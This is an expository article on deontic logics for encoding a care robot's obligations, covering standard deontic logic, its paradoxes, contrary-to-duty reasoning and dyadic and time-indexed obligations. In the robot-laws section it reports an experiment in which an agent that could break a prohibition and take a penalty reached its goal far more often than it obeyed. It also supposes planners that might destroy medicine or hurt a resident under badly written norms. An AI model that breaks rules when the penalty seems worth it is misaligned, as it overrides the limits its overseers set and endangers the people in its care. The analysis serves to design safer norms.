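# Deontic logics as formal languages for robot obligations and permissions

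## What a deontic logic is and why a robot might need one

Deontic logics are formal languages for stating what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden, with rules for deriving one such statement from others. Philosophers developed them to study moral and legal reasoning. Since the mid-2000s, some artificial intelligence researchers have proposed using them to write down the norms a robot should follow, so that a program can work out what those norms require in a given situation. In *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026) call deontic logics "the principal tool" for formalising norms, and they name assistive robots among the machines that must choose their actions under such norms.

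Take a care robot in a nursing home. It has a norm base, meaning the stored set of obligations, prohibitions and permissions that it reasons from. In English, the norm base reads:

1. The robot must give Ann, a resident, her medicine at nine.
2. If it does not give her the medicine, it must tell the nurse that she missed the dose.
3. If it does give her the medicine, it must not tell the nurse that she missed the dose.
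4. It may not enter a room without the occupant's consent.

That is the whole list. Nothing in it mentions opening a window.

A human carer would find little here confusing, but a program needs the norms in a form it can calculate with. Ordinary logic provides most, but not all, of the tools for this.

### Formulas, proofs and models

In propositional logic, the simplest kind, letters stand for declarative sentences. Let m stand for "the robot gives Ann her medicine at nine" and e for "the nine o'clock compartment of the pill dispenser is empty at five past". Connectives build longer formulas from letters: ¬m (not m), m ∧ e (m and e), m ∨ e (m or e, or both) and m → e (if m, then e). Whether a formula is true depends only on which of its letters are true. For instance, m → e is false only when m is true and e is false.

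A proof is a finite series of steps that leads from premises to a conclusion, where a fixed rule licenses each step. Suppose the robot has two premises, that a given dose leaves an empty compartment (m → e) and that the compartment is not empty (¬e). It can then prove that Ann did not get her medicine:

1. m → e (premise)
2. ¬e (premise)
3. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that m.
4. Then e, from lines 1 and 3. (The rule that takes "if p then q" and p to q has the name modus ponens.)
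5. Line 4 contradicts line 2, so the supposition was false: ¬m.

Logicians write Γ ⊢ φ when the formula φ can be proved from the set of formulas Γ, and Γ ⊬ φ when it cannot. Here Γ contains the two premises and φ is ¬m. Newell and Simon's Logic Theorist, one of the first AI programs, proved the general form of this argument in 1956. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, use it to introduce proof to readers who have never seen one. They favour proofs in this style, with suppositions made and then dropped, because people reason that way and can follow the result. Many automatic provers instead use resolution, whose output few people can read.

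To show that a conclusion cannot be proved from some premises, it is enough to find a counter-model, which is a model of the premises in which the conclusion is false. In propositional logic, a model is an assignment of true or false to every letter, and it is a model of some premises if it makes them all true. If the robot's second premise is changed to e, so that the compartment is empty, it does not follow that Ann had her medicine, because the nurse may have cleared the compartment herself. In that case e is true, m is false, and m → e is still true because its first part is false. Both premises are true and the conclusion is false, so {m → e, e} ⊬ m.

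A conclusion should be provable from a set of premises exactly when it is true in every model where those premises are true, and in classical logic it is. A proof system is sound if no deduction leads from true premises to a false conclusion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* puts it, and complete if it supplies a deduction for every valid argument. Soundness makes proof attractive for controlling a machine, but it guarantees a true conclusion only if all the premises are true.

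### Why "ought" needs its own operator

Suppose an engineer stores the first norm as the bare formula m, which would also record the fact that Ann gets her medicine. At five past nine the robot logs that she did not get it, so it also holds ¬m. It now has a contradiction, and in classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction. From m the robot can derive m ∨ x, for any sentence x, and from m ∨ x and ¬m it can derive x. A single missed dose therefore lets the robot conclude, for example, that every resident has agreed to let it in.

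A robot should not treat a norm as a description, because a norm still holds when it is violated. If the robot predicts that it will give Ann her medicine and then doesn't, it should give up the prediction, but if it ought to give her the medicine and doesn't, the obligation stands and the robot has violated it. The robot also can't infer that something is permitted from the fact that it happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) notes that obligations can be violated and that impermissible things do happen. Obligation differs in this respect from necessity, since whatever is necessarily true is true.

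Deontic logics therefore add an operator, usually O, where O m means "it ought to be that m". The formula O m ∧ ¬m then describes a violation without being a contradiction.

The obligation operator O cannot be a truth-functional connective like ∧ or →, because whether a sentence is true does not settle whether it ought to be true. Suppose that at nine the robot gives Ann her medicine and also bumps into a chair. "The robot gives Ann her medicine" and "the robot bumps into a chair" are then both true, but only the first describes something obligatory. So no truth table can determine whether Op is true from the truth value of p alone.

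Possible worlds solve this. A possible world is a complete way things could be, and in a small example it amounts to one assignment of true and false to the letters. Let w stand for "the robot opens the window". With m and w there are four worlds, one for each combination. The norms divide these worlds into acceptable and unacceptable ones. O p is true if p holds in every acceptable world. If p holds in at least one acceptable world, p is permitted, written P p. If it holds in none, p is forbidden, written F p. (The standard system also assumes that at least one world is acceptable, which rules out conflicting obligations.)

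Suppose the acceptable worlds are the two in which Ann gets her medicine, and that in the actual world she does not get it. O m is true because m holds in both acceptable worlds, and ¬m is true in the actual world. Both can be true because the actual world is not one of the acceptable ones.

Any one of the three notions can be used to define the other two. Most modern systems start from obligation and define F p as O ¬p and P p as ¬O ¬p. So the robot is forbidden to do what it is obliged not to do, and permitted to do anything else. The position of the negation matters, because ¬O m means that the robot need not give the medicine, while O ¬m means that it must not. If obligations never conflict, everything is exactly one of obligatory, forbidden or optional. Something is optional when neither it nor its opposite is obligatory. "Permitted" covers both the obligatory and the optional.

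### From von Wright to robots

The Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally published a symbolic logic of "ought" in 1926, but active research began with the 1951 paper *Deontic Logic* by the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. Von Wright remarked that logicians had hardly treated obligation. He took permission as the one undefined notion, called an act forbidden if it is not permitted, and called it obligatory if its omission is forbidden. He also showed how to use truth tables to test mechanically whether a statement in his system is a logical truth.

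In von Wright's 1951 system, letters stood for kinds of act, such as theft or smoking, rather than for sentences. If A is the name of an act, "A is obligatory and not-A" is not a sentence, so the system could not express the violation of an obligation (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *von Wright's 1951 System and SDL*). Other logicians soon let the letters stand for sentences, and von Wright followed them.

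Software agents had deontic operators before robots did. Mascardi, Martelli and Sterling (2003), in *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents*, describe IMPACT, a programming language that includes them. Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello brought the idea to robots in *Toward Ethical Robots via Mechanized Deontic Logic*, presented at a 2005 symposium on machine ethics (AAAI, 2005). They used a proof-building program to encode a logic of what agents ought to do. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024) describes their results as preliminary and notes that they lacked a guarantee that the program stops correctly, explicit proofs, and an explanation when the search for a proof fails.

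The 2006 paper by Bringsjord and colleagues turned the idea into a general method, in which a robot performs only actions that it can prove permissible, and tried it on two imaginary robots in an intensive care unit. The paper argued that people had to formalise an ethical code before a robot could use it, because machines could not work directly with natural language. That argument is weaker now that language models take instructions in English. The paper's argument about trust is stronger, because a robot may pass every test and still fail on the next case, while a proof covers every case that fits its premises.

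A robot gets many of its premises from sensors, which can be wrong. In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm push a cube across a grid of nine cells, with the centre cell off limits. They wrote the "robot laws" in a deontic logic whose rules can give way to stronger rules, and the planner discarded any push that it predicted would break them. Over 400 runs, the arm obeyed the law 64.7% of the time, 5.9 times as often as the same arm without the laws. The effect was large, but this is still a poor record for a prohibition. The arm had to read the cube's position from camera images, and errors in the reading gave the reasoner false premises. Adding a safety margin for those errors raised compliance to 88.7%.

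The logic also did not define what it means to keep out of a cell. The rule could apply to the cube's centre or to its whole footprint, and Waldner and colleagues found that this choice drastically changed the compliance rate.

A penalty may not do the same job as a prohibition, because an agent can decide that breaking the law is worth the penalty. In one arm of the experiment, the agent could break the law and take a penalty, and it reached its goal far more often than it obeyed. That result depends on the size of the penalty.

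### What the care robot's norms leave open

The first norm, written as O m, means that it ought to be the case that the robot gives Ann her medicine. The formula mentions the robot only in describing what ought to happen, and doesn't assign the obligation to it. If the formula were "it ought to be that Ann has her medicine", the nurse could satisfy it. A robot needs to know which obligations are its own. The formula also doesn't specify whom the robot owes the medicine to. If the robot owes it to Ann, perhaps she can release the robot by saying "not today", but perhaps she can't if the robot owes it to her doctor.

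The second norm applies only once the robot has broken the first, which makes it a contrary-to-duty obligation. The second and third norms together follow a pattern that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. If the robot misses the dose, the second norm requires it to tell the nurse. But it still ought to have given the medicine, and a robot that gives the medicine must not report a missed dose, so one line of reasoning concludes that it must not tell the nurse. People see at once that it should, but logicians have been trying to explain why in a formal system ever since Chisholm's paper. The most obvious translation into the standard system produces a contradiction.

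The fourth norm is difficult to apply partly because the robot may not know whether Ann consents. She may have consented without the robot hearing her, the robot may believe she consented when she was talking to somebody else, or she may have consented an hour ago and changed her mind. What the robot may do depends on what it knows and on what has happened since she consented, and O, P and F alone cannot express either. The norm also forbids entry without consent but doesn't specify whether consent gives permission to enter or only removes one prohibition. That depends on what permission is. If Ann is asleep behind a closed door at nine, the first norm requires the robot to enter and the fourth forbids it, and the norm base doesn't rank them.

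In the model above, both worlds in which Ann gets her medicine are acceptable, so opening the window is optional. But O m is also true in a model whose only acceptable world is one where she gets her medicine and the window stays shut, and there opening it is forbidden. If the window is open in the only acceptable world, opening it is obligatory. The robot therefore cannot prove from O m that opening the window is permitted (P w) or that it is forbidden (F w), and the other three norms do not help. If the robot does only what it can prove is permitted, it will leave the window shut even when the room is stuffy, but if it avoids only what it can prove is forbidden, it is free to open the window over Ann's bed even when it is cold in January.

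## The standard system and its paradoxes

Standard deontic logic (SDL) is the most cited and most studied deontic logic, and many later systems began as attempts to repair it. It adds the operator O, two axioms and one rule to propositional logic. These are enough to derive, in a few lines, formulas that no engineer would want a robot to act on.

### Axioms and rules

SDL has these parts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Deontic Logic* sets out:

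- Every tautology of propositional logic is an axiom.
- The distribution axiom is O(p → q) → (O p → O q). If it ought to be that p implies q, and it ought to be that p, then it ought to be that q.
- The no-conflict axiom is O p → ¬O ¬p.
- Modus ponens carries over from propositional logic.
- The necessitation rule makes every theorem obligatory: if ⊢ p, then ⊢ O p.

P p abbreviates ¬O ¬p and F p abbreviates O ¬p, so neither needs its own axioms. The no-conflict axiom can be written as O p → P p, which means that whatever ought to be is permitted.

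Necessitation applies only to formulas that can be proved from no premises. Bringsjord and colleagues warn that it is easy to misread as a rule that leads from the fact that p to the conclusion that p ought to be. Suppose the robot proves from its sensor log that Ann did not get her medicine. If it applied necessitation to that result, it would conclude that she ought not to have got it, and it would treat every other failure it proved as obligatory too. Even when used correctly, the rule makes O(m ∨ ¬m) a theorem, so something is always obligatory. That seems wrong for a universe with no agents, but it is harmless in a robot, which cannot violate a tautology.

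Two consequences of these axioms cause most of the paradoxes below. One is the inheritance rule, under which O p implies O q whenever p logically implies q.

1. ⊢ p → q (given)
2. ⊢ O(p → q) (necessitation)
3. ⊢ O(p → q) → (O p → O q) (distribution)
4. ⊢ O p → O q (modus ponens)

The other is aggregation, (O p ∧ O q) → O(p ∧ q). It comes from applying inheritance to the tautology p → (q → (p ∧ q)) and then using distribution.

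### Ideal worlds

A model of SDL has a set of worlds and a relation that links each world to the worlds that are acceptable, or ideal, relative to it, so norms can differ from one world to another. O p is true at a world if p holds at all the worlds that are ideal relative to it, P p if p holds at some of them, and F p if p holds at none.

The relation has to meet one condition, seriality, which means that every world has at least one ideal world. Seriality makes the no-conflict axiom true. If p holds at every ideal world, and there is at least one, then ¬p is false at that world, so O ¬p is false. Without seriality, a world could have no ideal worlds, and every formula of the form O p would be true at it because there would be no ideal world where p was false.

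A model can also rank the worlds from better to worse and count the best ones as ideal. This gives the same logic, as long as there are always best ones.

### Ross's paradox

In 1941 the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross attacked the idea that one command can follow logically from another. His example was a letter that somebody had to post. For the care robot, let m again stand for "the robot gives Ann her medicine" and d for "the robot destroys the medicine".

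1. O m (premise)
2. ⊢ m → (m ∨ d) (tautology)
3. ⊢ O m → O(m ∨ d) (inheritance)
4. O(m ∨ d) (modus ponens)

So it ought to be that the robot gives Ann the medicine or destroys it. The robot can satisfy line 4 by tipping the pills down the sink, and a planner that treated every derived obligation as a separate task and looked for the easiest way to complete each one might do that. If the robot misses a dose and does not destroy the medicine, it violates line 4 as well as line 1, so a robot that tries to minimise violations has a reason to destroy the medicine. However, SDL does not derive O d from O(m ∨ d) and ¬m, since it could be that in every ideal world the robot gives the medicine and destroys nothing.

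Many logicians think the inference is harmless. Hansen's *The Paradoxes of Deontic Logic* reports that Føllesdal and Hilpinen found it no more paradoxical than inferring p ∨ q from p, and that von Wright, who had once called it "odd", later decided that it was not paradoxical at all. Their case is good if O p means that p is necessary for meeting all the demands of some authority. If the robot cannot meet all the demands unless it gives the medicine, then it cannot meet them all unless it gives the medicine or destroys it. This does not imply that destroying the medicine is enough to meet them.

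But a derived obligation then gives very little guidance. Hansen points out that once there is a single command, even the worst behaviour satisfies infinitely many commands derived from it. So the defence works for a robot that checks each plan against all its obligations together, since O m is still among them, but not for a robot that works through them one at a time.

Some defenders argue that "Joan ought to go to class or burn down the philosophy department" is true but misleading when Joan ought to go to class. Speakers are expected to be as informative as they can, so anyone who knew that she ought to go to class would simply say so. Cariani's *'Ought' and Resolution Semantics* (2013) objects that "or" behaves differently after "ought" than after the "must" of inference, and that a general rule of conversation does not explain the difference. The defence also concerns only what people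 say, so it does not stop a planner from acting on the formula.

### The Good Samaritan

Arthur Prior's 1958 paradox starts from a duty to help a man who has been robbed. In the nursing home version, suppose Ann has cut her arm and the robot ought to treat the injury. Let i stand for "Ann is injured" and t for "the robot treats her injury".

1. O(t ∧ i) (premise)
2. ⊢ (t ∧ i) → i (tautology)
3. O i (inheritance and modus ponens)

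It now ought to be that Ann is injured. If the robot took this as a goal, it would have a reason to hurt her whenever she was well and would count preventing a fall as a violation. If its norm base also contains O ¬i, as it should, the two formulas contradict each other.

The usual defence, that the duty in line 1 is really conditional and should be written i → O t, does not always prevent the paradox. Given that Ann is injured, this formula yields O t and not O i. But nobody can treat an injury that doesn't exist. If the robot's background knowledge includes t → i as true in every world, then every ideal world with treatment also has an injury, so O i follows again.

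If the engineer instead chooses an act that does not require an injury, such as bandaging Ann's arm (b), O i no longer follows. But if it also ought to be that Ann is not injured, aggregation gives O(¬i ∧ b), so it ought to be that Ann is uninjured and her arm is bandaged. This is less dangerous than O i, but still absurd. SDL bases obligations only on what happens in ideal worlds, and nobody is hurt in those worlds, so they contain no response to an injury.

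Cariani finds the linguist Paul Portner's proposal for this paradox convincing. Portner treats the injury as a presupposition, so the speaker considers only worlds in which Ann is already hurt. O i is then trivially true, and the robot can do nothing about it. This works for a cut that has already happened, but not for a standing norm to treat injuries, which must also apply to the robot when nobody is hurt.

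*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) also argues that there is no real paradox. It writes norms in answer set programming, a language of rules and constraints, and treats an obligation as a constraint that excludes certain worlds. "If Smith is robbed, Jones ought to help him" excludes the worlds where Smith is robbed and Jones does not help. It allows worlds without a robbery, so it does not make robbery a goal. However, an obligation to treat Ann would then exclude the world in which the robot has failed to treat her, and a robot in that world still needs to know what it ought to do.

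### Giving up inheritance

Both paradoxes depend on inheritance, so the obvious remedy is to drop it. Danielsson (2008) remarks that little of von Wright's 1951 logic is left without it, and suggests this may be why so many people have tried to make Ross's inference look normal.

A robot also needs inheritance, the rule that whatever an obligatory act entails is obligatory too. In Cariani's example, if you ought to give pets food that isn't poisonous, then you ought to give them food. Prohibitions depend on the rule even more. If a robot may not enter a room without consent, inheritance implies that it may not enter without consent while carrying flowers. Hansen makes the same point with the example of a thief who reads Proust. Without inheritance, a robot that avoided only what it could prove forbidden could get around any prohibition by adding a detail.

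In 2005, Danielsson proposed a compromise in which O p follows from O(p ∧ q) only if p could fail both when q is true and when q is false. This condition blocks Ross's inference in its original form, but Hansen showed that adding one unrelated duty is enough to restore it.

1. O m and O c (premises)
2. O(m ∧ c) (aggregation)
3. O((m ∨ d) ∧ ((m ∨ ¬d) ∧ c)) (line 2 rewritten, since m is equivalent to (m ∨ d) ∧ (m ∨ ¬d))
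4. O(m ∨ d) (the restricted rule)

The restricted rule allows the last step because, if the robot neither gives nor destroys the medicine, m ∨ d is false and the truth of the rest of line 3 depends only on whether the robot charges its battery.

The compromise also does not solve a problem that matters more for robots. The legal theorist Ota Weinberger imagined someone who ought to keep the window closed and play the piano. By inheritance, this person ought to play the piano, although playing with the window open may be forbidden. Similarly, a robot that ought to check the label and give the medicine can derive that it ought to give the medicine. If its label reader is broken and it acts on that formula alone, it will give Ann unchecked pills. The defence that O p states only a necessary condition again works only for a robot that never acts on one obligation in isolation.

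*A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) restricts inheritance in its proof system. In its version of the Good Samaritan paradox, the derivation of the whole conjunction counts as a proof, but a derivation of one conjunct inside it does not.

Cariani replaces the ideal worlds with a short, ranked list of options and a cut-off for what is acceptable. An agent ought to do something if all the best options are ways of doing it and no option below the cut-off is. For the robot, the options might be to give the medicine, leave it in the drawer or destroy it. "Give it or destroy it" fails this test, because destroying it is below the cut-off. "Feed the pets" passes, because giving them poisoned food is not normally on the list. The approach suits robots because a robot's planner already has a list of actions, but it makes the robot's obligations depend on how finely somebody divided up those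 actions.

### Conflicting duties

When Ann is asleep behind her closed door at nine, the duty to give her the medicine conflicts with the norm about consent. Let n stand for "the robot enters Ann's room at nine".

1. O n (premise)
2. O ¬n (premise)
3. O n → ¬O ¬n (no-conflict axiom)
4. ¬O ¬n (modus ponens)

Lines 2 and 4 contradict each other, so every formula follows, including P x for any action x. If the robot's safeguard is to act only when it can prove an action permissible, the safeguard no longer blocks any action.

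Removing the no-conflict axiom is not enough. Aggregation still gives O(n ∧ ¬n) from lines 1 and 2. A contradiction implies any x, so inheritance gives O x for every x, a result logicians call deontic explosion. The robot no longer proves false statements about the residents, but it still proves both that it ought to unlock the drug cabinet and that it ought to keep it locked.

Defenders of SDL reply that it covers only what one ought to do all things considered. If I have promised to meet you for lunch and my child is choking, I have two reasons to act but only one final obligation, which is to get the child to hospital. On this view, the engineer should settle conflicts first and then give SDL the result. Bringsjord and colleagues likewise call the no-conflict axiom "intuitively self-evident" in general, though their conditions for a robot's conduct allow for "ties and conflicts among available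 actions".

This leaves the hard part of the problem outside the logic, because SDL cannot weigh one norm against another. In some conflicts, neither norm outweighs the other, as when I promise one friend to meet Jones and another friend not to. *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg, 2014) uses a theorem prover to find inconsistent norms in advance. But the care robot's norms become inconsistent only when Ann is asleep with the door closed, so the engineer would have to think of that case before running the check.

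Other logics tolerate conflict by giving up aggregation, limiting inheritance, or changing negation so that a contradiction no longer implies everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that each of these changes also blocks good inferences. Suppose the robot also ought to visit Tom, and ought to give him a letter if it visits him. It should follow that the robot ought to give him the letter, whatever happens with Ann's door, but under any of these changes it doesn't. Adaptive logics, which suspend the SDL principles only for the obligations in conflict, keep most such inferences.

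Many conflicts between obligations come from circumstances rather than logic. For example, a robot may be obliged to give medicine at nine to each of two residents in different rooms. These obligations are consistent as formulas, so SDL alone does not detect the conflict and derives an obligation to do both.

### What SDL cannot express

Bringsjord and colleagues observe that SDL has no agents and no actions, and they wrote their hospital example in a logic that has both. Because SDL lacks agents, it has only one formula, "it ought to be that the window is not open", for both "the robot must not open the window" and "the robot must see to it that the window stays shut". The second requirement might oblige the robot to stop the nurse from opening it. *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (2024) adds that being permitted to ensure an outcome differs from being permitted to let it happen,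 a distinction that earlier work had not discussed, even for logics with agents.

SDL also has no term for the act that brings a state of affairs about, or for what happens along the way, because its letters stand only for states of affairs. For example, a norm about where the medicine ends up does not specify which rooms the robot may cross to get it there.

The formula O m also leaves out time. It doesn't specify when the obligation begins or lapses, so it doesn't settle whether the robot still owes the nine o'clock dose at ten. If an ideal world is one where nobody ever violates any norm, past or future, it has no thieves, and the drug cabinet there doesn't need to be locked. The robot ought to lock the cabinet because the actual world does have thieves.

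Conditional obligations cause the most trouble. The formula m ∨ d has the same truth table as ¬m → d, so Ross's O(m ∨ d) is equivalent to O(¬m → d). If the engineer writes "if p, then it ought to be that q" as O(p → q), a robot that fails to give the medicine ought to destroy it. Any other act could replace d, so a robot that missed one dose would be obliged to perform every act. Prior published this problem in 1954. Writing p → O q instead leads to difficulties with Chisholm's puzzle. Hansen recounts that von Wright considered Prior's problem a "real difficulty", withdrew his own formula for conditional obligation, and introduced an operator with two places, one for the obligation and one for its condition.

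## Conditional obligations and what to do after a violation

Chisholm's 1963 puzzle shows how badly SDL handles contrary-to-duty obligations, such as the care robot's duty to tell the nurse about a missed dose. In Chisholm's example, a man ought to go and help his neighbours, but he doesn't go. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them.

For the care robot, let m again stand for "the robot gives Ann her medicine at nine", and let r stand for "the robot tells the nurse that Ann missed the dose". The four sentences become:

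1. It ought to be that the robot gives Ann her medicine.
2. It ought to be that if the robot gives her the medicine, it does not report a missed dose.
3. If the robot does not give her the medicine, it ought to report a missed dose.
4. The robot does not give her the medicine.

This situation could happen in any nursing home, so a good translation of the sentences has to be consistent. It also has to keep them independent, because none of them follows from the others.

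### The contradiction in SDL

The translation closest to the English gives the first four lines below.

1. O m (premise)
2. O(m → ¬r) (premise)
3. ¬m → O r (premise)
4. ¬m (premise)
5. O m → O ¬r (line 2 and the distribution axiom)
6. O ¬r (lines 1 and 5, modus ponens)
7. O r (lines 3 and 4, modus ponens)
8. ¬O ¬r (line 7 and the no-conflict axiom)

Lines 6 and 8 contradict each other. Even without the no-conflict axiom, the robot would still be obliged both to report and not to report, and deontic explosion would then make everything obligatory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* (2022) adds that the original story contains no dilemma, so a translation should not produce one.

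In line 2 the O stands outside the conditional, and in line 3 it stands inside. An engineer could try moving either one.

| "If given, don't report" | "If not given, report" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(m → ¬r) | ¬m → O r | Contradiction |
| m → O ¬r | ¬m → O r | The left formula follows from ¬m |
| O(m → ¬r) | O(¬m → r) | The right formula follows from O m, and the robot ought not to report |
| m → O ¬r | O(¬m → r) | Both formulas are redundant, and the robot has no duty either way about reporting |

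Neither m → O ¬r nor O(¬m → r) captures what the nursing home meant. The first is true simply because m is false, which also makes "if the robot gives the medicine, it ought to set off the fire alarm" true. The second follows from O m by inheritance, but so does O(¬m → ¬r), which would have the robot keep quiet about the missed dose.

The version with both O's inside the conditionals at least yields O r. But it also contains O m, and aggregation combines them into O(m ∧ r), a duty to give Ann her medicine and report that she didn't get it. Logicians call this the pragmatic oddity. In a nursing home it could be dangerous, since a nurse who believed the report might give Ann a second dose.

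Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledged in 2006 that in their proposal "no provision is made for what to do" in a situation that is already "fundamentally immoral". They expected people to cause most such situations, writing that "even if robots never ethically fail, humans will". They set out Chisholm's puzzle with a surgeon who fails to operate, derived the contradiction, and wrote that they were working to mechanise logics that avoid it. In *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*, Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015) ran the same hospital example through a theorem prover in plain SDL, also without a rule for what a robot should do after breaking its code.

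### Obligations in the best available worlds

One solution is von Wright's two-place operator O(B/A), which means that B ought to be the case, given A. Bengt Hansson gave this dyadic obligation its usual semantics in 1969, and David Lewis and Lennart Åqvist developed it. The semantics uses the whole ranking of worlds from better to worse, not only the best worlds. *Dyadic obligations* (2024) defines O(B/A) as holding if B is true in all the best worlds in which A is true.

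An unconditional obligation is then a special case of a conditional one. O B abbreviates O(B/⊤), where ⊤ is any tautology. The condition rules out no worlds, so B must hold in the best worlds overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic* notes that almost everyone in the field has accepted this definition.

With m and r there are four worlds, which an engineer might rank like this:

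| Rank | Medicine | Report of a missed dose |
|---|---|---|
| Best | given | no |
| Second | not given | yes |
| Third | given | yes, falsely |
| Worst | not given | no |

The robot gives the medicine in the best world, so O m holds. Of the two worlds where it gives the medicine, the better one has no report, so O(¬r/m) holds. Of the two where it doesn't, the better one has a report, so O(r/¬m) holds. All three norms are true together, even if Ann gets no medicine in the actual world.

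The three norms are also independent. If the engineer swapped the second-best and worst worlds, O(r/¬m) would fail and the other two norms would still hold. An engineer who worried about double doses could rank the false report last without changing any of the three norms.

The contradiction disappears because a dyadic obligation may no longer hold when something is added to its condition. O(¬r/⊤) is true here, since the best world has no report, but O(¬r/¬m) is false. In SDL, by contrast, O(p → q) always implies O((p ∧ s) → q).

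Logicians disagree about what conditions the ranking must meet. Lewis's definition requires only that some world with both A and B rank above every world with A and without B, so it works even when there is no best world. In a small example like this one, it gives the same answers. Åqvist's weakest system, E, allows any ranking, while his strongest, G, requires that any two worlds be comparable. The care robot's norms do not determine whether a false report is worse than a silent omission, so they do not provide the complete ranking that G requires.

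A ranking also treats exceptions as violations. Suppose the robot must not wake residents at night, except that it must wake them when the doctor makes a night round. In the best worlds, the robot wakes nobody at night, but in the best of the worlds with a night round, it wakes residents. So none of the best worlds has a night round, and it ought to be that the doctor doesn't make one, though the norms were never meant to rule out night rounds. An engineer can avoid this by writing the exception into the original norm ("do not wake residents unless the doctor is making a round"), but must then foresee every exception.

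### Two kinds of detachment

At five past nine the robot needs an instruction, and O(r/¬m) is still conditional. Deriving an unconditional obligation from a conditional one is called detachment, and there are two rules for it:

- Factual detachment: from A and O(B/A), infer O B.
- Deontic detachment: from O A and O(B/A), infer O B.

Using both rules brings back the contradiction, because r becomes both obligatory and forbidden. Factual detachment yields O r from ¬m and O(r/¬m), and deontic detachment yields O ¬r from O m and O(¬r/m).

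Rankings validate deontic detachment. If the robot gives the medicine in all the best worlds, and there is no report in the best worlds where it gives the medicine, then there is no report in the best worlds overall. Factual detachment fails, because the fact that Ann got no medicine does not change which worlds are best overall. So a robot that reasons only from the ranking will conclude, after missing the dose, that it ought not to report the missed dose.

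A robot therefore needs some form of factual detachment to act after a violation, but it also needs deontic detachment. Suppose it must check the label if it gives the medicine. At five to nine, it should derive the duty to check the label from its duty to give the medicine. With only factual detachment, it couldn't derive the duty to check until it had given the medicine.

Unrestricted factual detachment can also produce a contradiction when the robot knows more than the condition mentions. Suppose the robot ought to report a missed dose, O(r/¬m), but ought not to if the doctor has cancelled that dose (c), O(¬r/(¬m ∧ c)). Both obligations can be true in the same ranking, but if the dose is missed and the doctor has cancelled it, detaching from both gives a contradiction. Loewer and Belzer (1983), in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, therefore read a ranking's conditional obligations as prima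 facie, meaning that further facts can defeat them.

### The gentle murderer

James Forrester published a shorter puzzle in 1984. In it, Smith ought not to kill Jones, but if he does, he ought to kill him gently. Smith does kill him. In the robot version, n stands for "the robot enters Ann's room without her consent" and q for "the robot enters Ann's room quietly without her consent".

1. O ¬n (premise)
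2. n → O q (premise)
3. n (premise)
4. O q (lines 2 and 3, modus ponens)
5. ⊢ q → n (entering quietly is a way of entering)
6. O n (lines 4 and 5, inheritance)

The robot now has an obligation to enter without consent and an obligation not to. This derivation uses inheritance, whereas Chisholm's used deontic detachment, so a logic that avoids Chisholm's puzzle only by giving up deontic detachment can still produce this conflict.

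If worlds are ranked so that staying out is best, entering quietly is next and entering noisily is worst, then O ¬n (the robot ought to stay out) and O(q/n) (if it enters, it ought to enter quietly) are both true. Inheritance still applies to the part before the stroke, but it only lets us derive O(n/n) from O(q/n), which means that the robot enters in the best worlds in which it enters.

Every formula of the form O(A/A) is trivially true in a ranking, but it can still mislead a robot. A robot that applied factual detachment to O(n/n), where n means that it enters, would conclude as it entered that it ought to be entering, even if it was only halfway through the door and should back out. So the robot needs to know whether a violation can still be repaired before it detaches an obligation from it.

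*A logic for default deontic reasoning* uses a different safeguard, requiring the obligations that its rules produce to be consistent with the known facts. Once the robot has entered the room, the rule against entering no longer produces an obligation, but the rule about entering quietly does. This is the right result for a robot already in the room, though it again depends on recording the entry as a fact only once it can no longer be prevented.

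### From a ranking to an instruction

Loewer and Belzer mainly object that Lewis's logic cannot express what anyone actually ought to do. O m describes the best worlds, but the actual world may be far from the best, and even O(r/¬m) describes only the best worlds in which the robot violates O m. They address this by adding time to the logic.

One approach uses Lewis's ranking as the system of values for histories, meaning complete courses of events. What ought to be at time t is whatever holds in all the best histories still open at t. Formally, O_t B is true in a history h if B is true in every history that matches h up to t and that no other such history ranks above.

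Before nine, all four of the care robot's outcomes are open. In the best one, the robot gives the medicine and doesn't report, so it ought to give the medicine and ought not to report. If it has missed the dose by nine, only two outcomes remain, and the better one includes a report, so the robot now ought to report. The two obligations about reporting don't conflict because they hold at different times. Deontic detachment gives the earlier one, and factual detachment gives the later one.

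The first of two complications concerns relevance. A robot never knows everything that has happened, so it needs to know that the missed dose is enough, on its own, to settle whether it ought to report. Loewer and Belzer make this an explicit premise and illustrate it with the Riggs inheritance case. Riggs's grandfather had left him money in a valid will, which was a reason to let him inherit, but the court decided against Riggs because he had murdered his grandfather. A program that detached "Riggs ought to inherit" from the valid will would have failed to account for the murder.

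The other complication is that whatever can no longer change counts as obligatory. At five past nine, Ann has missed her nine o'clock dose in every history that is still possible, so it now "ought" to be that she missed it. Loewer and Belzer accept this for deciding what to do next, and add a backward-looking operator for judging past conduct. With this operator, the robot can log that at a minute before nine it was obligated to give her the medicine.

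Taking time into account does not obviously help with every case. In one well-known example, there ought to be no dogs, and if there are none, there ought to be no warning sign, but if there are dogs, there ought to be a sign. When there are dogs, the duty to have none continues alongside the duty to have a sign. The same problem arises in a nursing home when a floor that ought to be dry is wet and needs a warning sign. For a robot that can act, though, taking time into account still resolves most of the difficulty. If mopping takes ten minutes, the floor will be wet for the next ten minutes whatever the robot does, so the best course still open is to put up the sign, mop, and take the sign down.

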